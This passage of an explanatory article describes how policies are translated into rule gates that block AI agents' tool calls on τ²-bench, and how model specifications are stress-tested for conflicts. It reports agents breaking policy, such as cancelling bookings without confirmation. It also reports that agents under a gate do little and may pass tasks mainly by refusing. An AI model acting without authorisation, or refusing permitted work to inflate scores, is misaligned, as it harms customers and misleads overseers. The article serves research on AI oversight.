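- A **precondition** blocks the tool until its condition is true. For example, the agent can't cancel until the customer has confirmed.

When a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. The rules "speak unless somebody else is present" and "stay silent unless Anna is alone" differ in the same way. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

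The translation has four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. The language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It can use only conditions from a fixed list, which people prepared, and it does the whole job five times.
3. A program checks each candidate for faults and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then keeps the rules that came up in a majority of the five attempts.
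4. A program writes out the remaining rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

The third step is necessary because many candidate rules would have stopped the agent from working. In the shop, the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers.

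| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| requires the customer's yes just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| reads information that the tool call doesn't contain | 8 | 1 |
| has a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| total | 29 | 7 |

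After this step and the removal of duplicates, the airline had ten rules and the shop had five.

In Omar's case, the agent might call the cancellation tool before he has agreed. The gate blocks the call and returns the rule and the policy sentence, so the agent can ask him. Once he agrees, the next call goes through. His agreement covers only that call, so the agent must ask again before cancelling a second reservation.

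### What the gate gained

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since the gate's own rules would have missed the gate's own mistakes.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline: changes that violated the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline: tasks passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
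| Shop: changes that violated the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop: tasks passed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Shop: tasks passed without a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations fell sharply in both settings. The differences in tasks passed on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to pass a task on all of two, three or four attempts. In the shop, 52 of the 239 runs that passed without the gate contained a violation, so a score based only on the final database can miss many violations.

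Much of the effect depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues required a separate yes for each change. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline's violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. In the shop, the gain in tasks passed without a violation falls from 6.8 points to 0.7.

The gate also makes the agent do less. In the airline conversations, the agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. By Yu and colleagues' count, most of the missing changes were violations. But a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, made only 28 changes in 250 airline conversations with the gate and still passed 117 of them, so it passed at least 89 without changing anything. Some tasks in τ²-bench require the agent to refuse, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, so an agent that refused every request might have got most of Llama's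 score.

### Errors in the translation

A rule can pass all the checks for faults and still mean something different from the policy. In a trial with the telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows one.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations through the gate. In conversations that the agent had passed without a gate, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, so the rule was probably wrong.

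The replay catches only extreme cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the airline rule about basic economy tickets is too broad. The policy lets customers with these tickets change cabin but not flights. The original τ-bench has no separate tool for changing cabin, so a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights probably blocks permitted upgrades too.

Other errors are omissions. With the gate on, 40 changes in the shop still violated the policy. Of these, 21 broke two clauses that the translation had left out, one about where refunds may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, nearly all because the rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

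Larger models make such mistakes too. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model for the translation, it produced a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools, and the gate's own checks removed it. But those checks test each rule separately, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tools needed to satisfy the other.

Other systems check the translation differently. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the policy into Datalog, a logic language for databases, then checks that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a proof that the checking code matches a formal specification. But a language model also writes that specification from the policy, so code that matches it can still get the policy wrong, for example on refunds.

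### Facts the gate takes on trust

The gate accepts facts only from tool call results and the customer's own messages, not from the agent's claims. So an agent that wrongly believes Omar has agreed can't cancel on that basis.

But the gate can't detect errors in the database. If a clerk entered the wrong booking time, the gate applies the 24-hour rule to the wrong time. It also can't verify whether Omar is ill. Even the hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations don't check whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling, so cancelling an insured ticket because of a change of plan doesn't count as a violation.

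The list of conditions is a further assumption. People wrote 34 of them for the three τ²-bench settings, each with code that decides whether it is true. The checks don't show that a condition means what the policy means. Such conditions work for booking times and ticket classes, but N1 would need one such as "someone who isn't entitled to the information can hear", which can't be written as a simple database lookup.

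Some systems use a language model to fill in such facts. *VeriGuard* (2025) proves properties of its policy code in advance, but at run time a language model reads the agent's data and supplies the values the code needs. The proof doesn't cover those values, so if the model wrongly enters "insured", the agent will still cancel the ticket.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the work into smaller parts. A language model reads the policy and, for each tool that changes the database, writes a list of yes-or-no questions, a formula that combines the answers into a decision, and a program that looks for violations in the records. In Omar's case, the program could calculate the 77 hours, and a reviewer could answer whether he had given a health reason. An engineer can then see which answer was wrong.

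In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the verifier is a second language model that makes the whole decision. It reads the policy and the conversation before each change, and its checklist is only a guide, so it can make an exception that no rule anticipated. Yu and colleagues built their own version of this verifier and found that it made conversations take 74% longer on average, while their gate takes microseconds to reach a decision.

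A gate, like the calculus of Olson and colleagues, can block an action but can't prompt one, so it could enforce N1 but not N2. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) addresses this limitation for an in-car assistant. One of its rules checks the position of every window and, for each one open by more than a set amount, creates an obligation that names it, much as each dose creates an instance of N2.

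### Policies that contradict themselves

Yu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check 160 changes. When given only the clauses that their hand-written rules covered, it agreed with those rules about half the time. In 30 of the 77 disagreements, Claude got the facts wrong, for example by treating bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour rule. Another 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause, specifically whether one yes could cover several changes and whether the agent had to list the details first.

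Model specifications have similar problems. AI companies write these documents to set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in such documents by finding requests that models answer differently.

Researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, and had language models write requests that set two of the values against each other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure how much the twelve models disagreed. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of 300,000 requests, and most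 models diverged on more than 70,000.

Disagreement between different companies' models is expected because each company trains its models differently, so a comparison of five OpenAI models that share one published specification is more useful. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (also one of the five) judged whether each answer complied with the specification, and the majority decided. All five answers failed or were doubtful for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, 5.1% of requests where the five models disagreed strongly, and 9.7% of those at the highest level of disagreement.

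If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies. In one example, a user asks for information that could help legitimate research or do harm. Providing it breaks the safety restrictions, but refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions". OpenAI's specification ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's first, then the developer's, then the user's. This ranking is a form of *lex superior*, but it can't settle the example because both principles come from OpenAI.

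Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause such conflicts, so the percentages don't measure how often the conflicts arise in ordinary use. The judges were also unreliable. Any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% while o3 found fault with 35.5%.

Some of the judges' disagreements point to unclear wording in the policy. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one OpenAI model supplied it. O3 judged that the response complied because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science broke the requirement to be accurate.

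OpenAI could settle the curriculum case by adding a sentence about omissions. The research example is harder because OpenAI would have to rank two of its own rules. If "assume best intentions" always came first, the model would help anyone who claimed to be a researcher, but it would turn away real researchers if the safety restriction always took priority.
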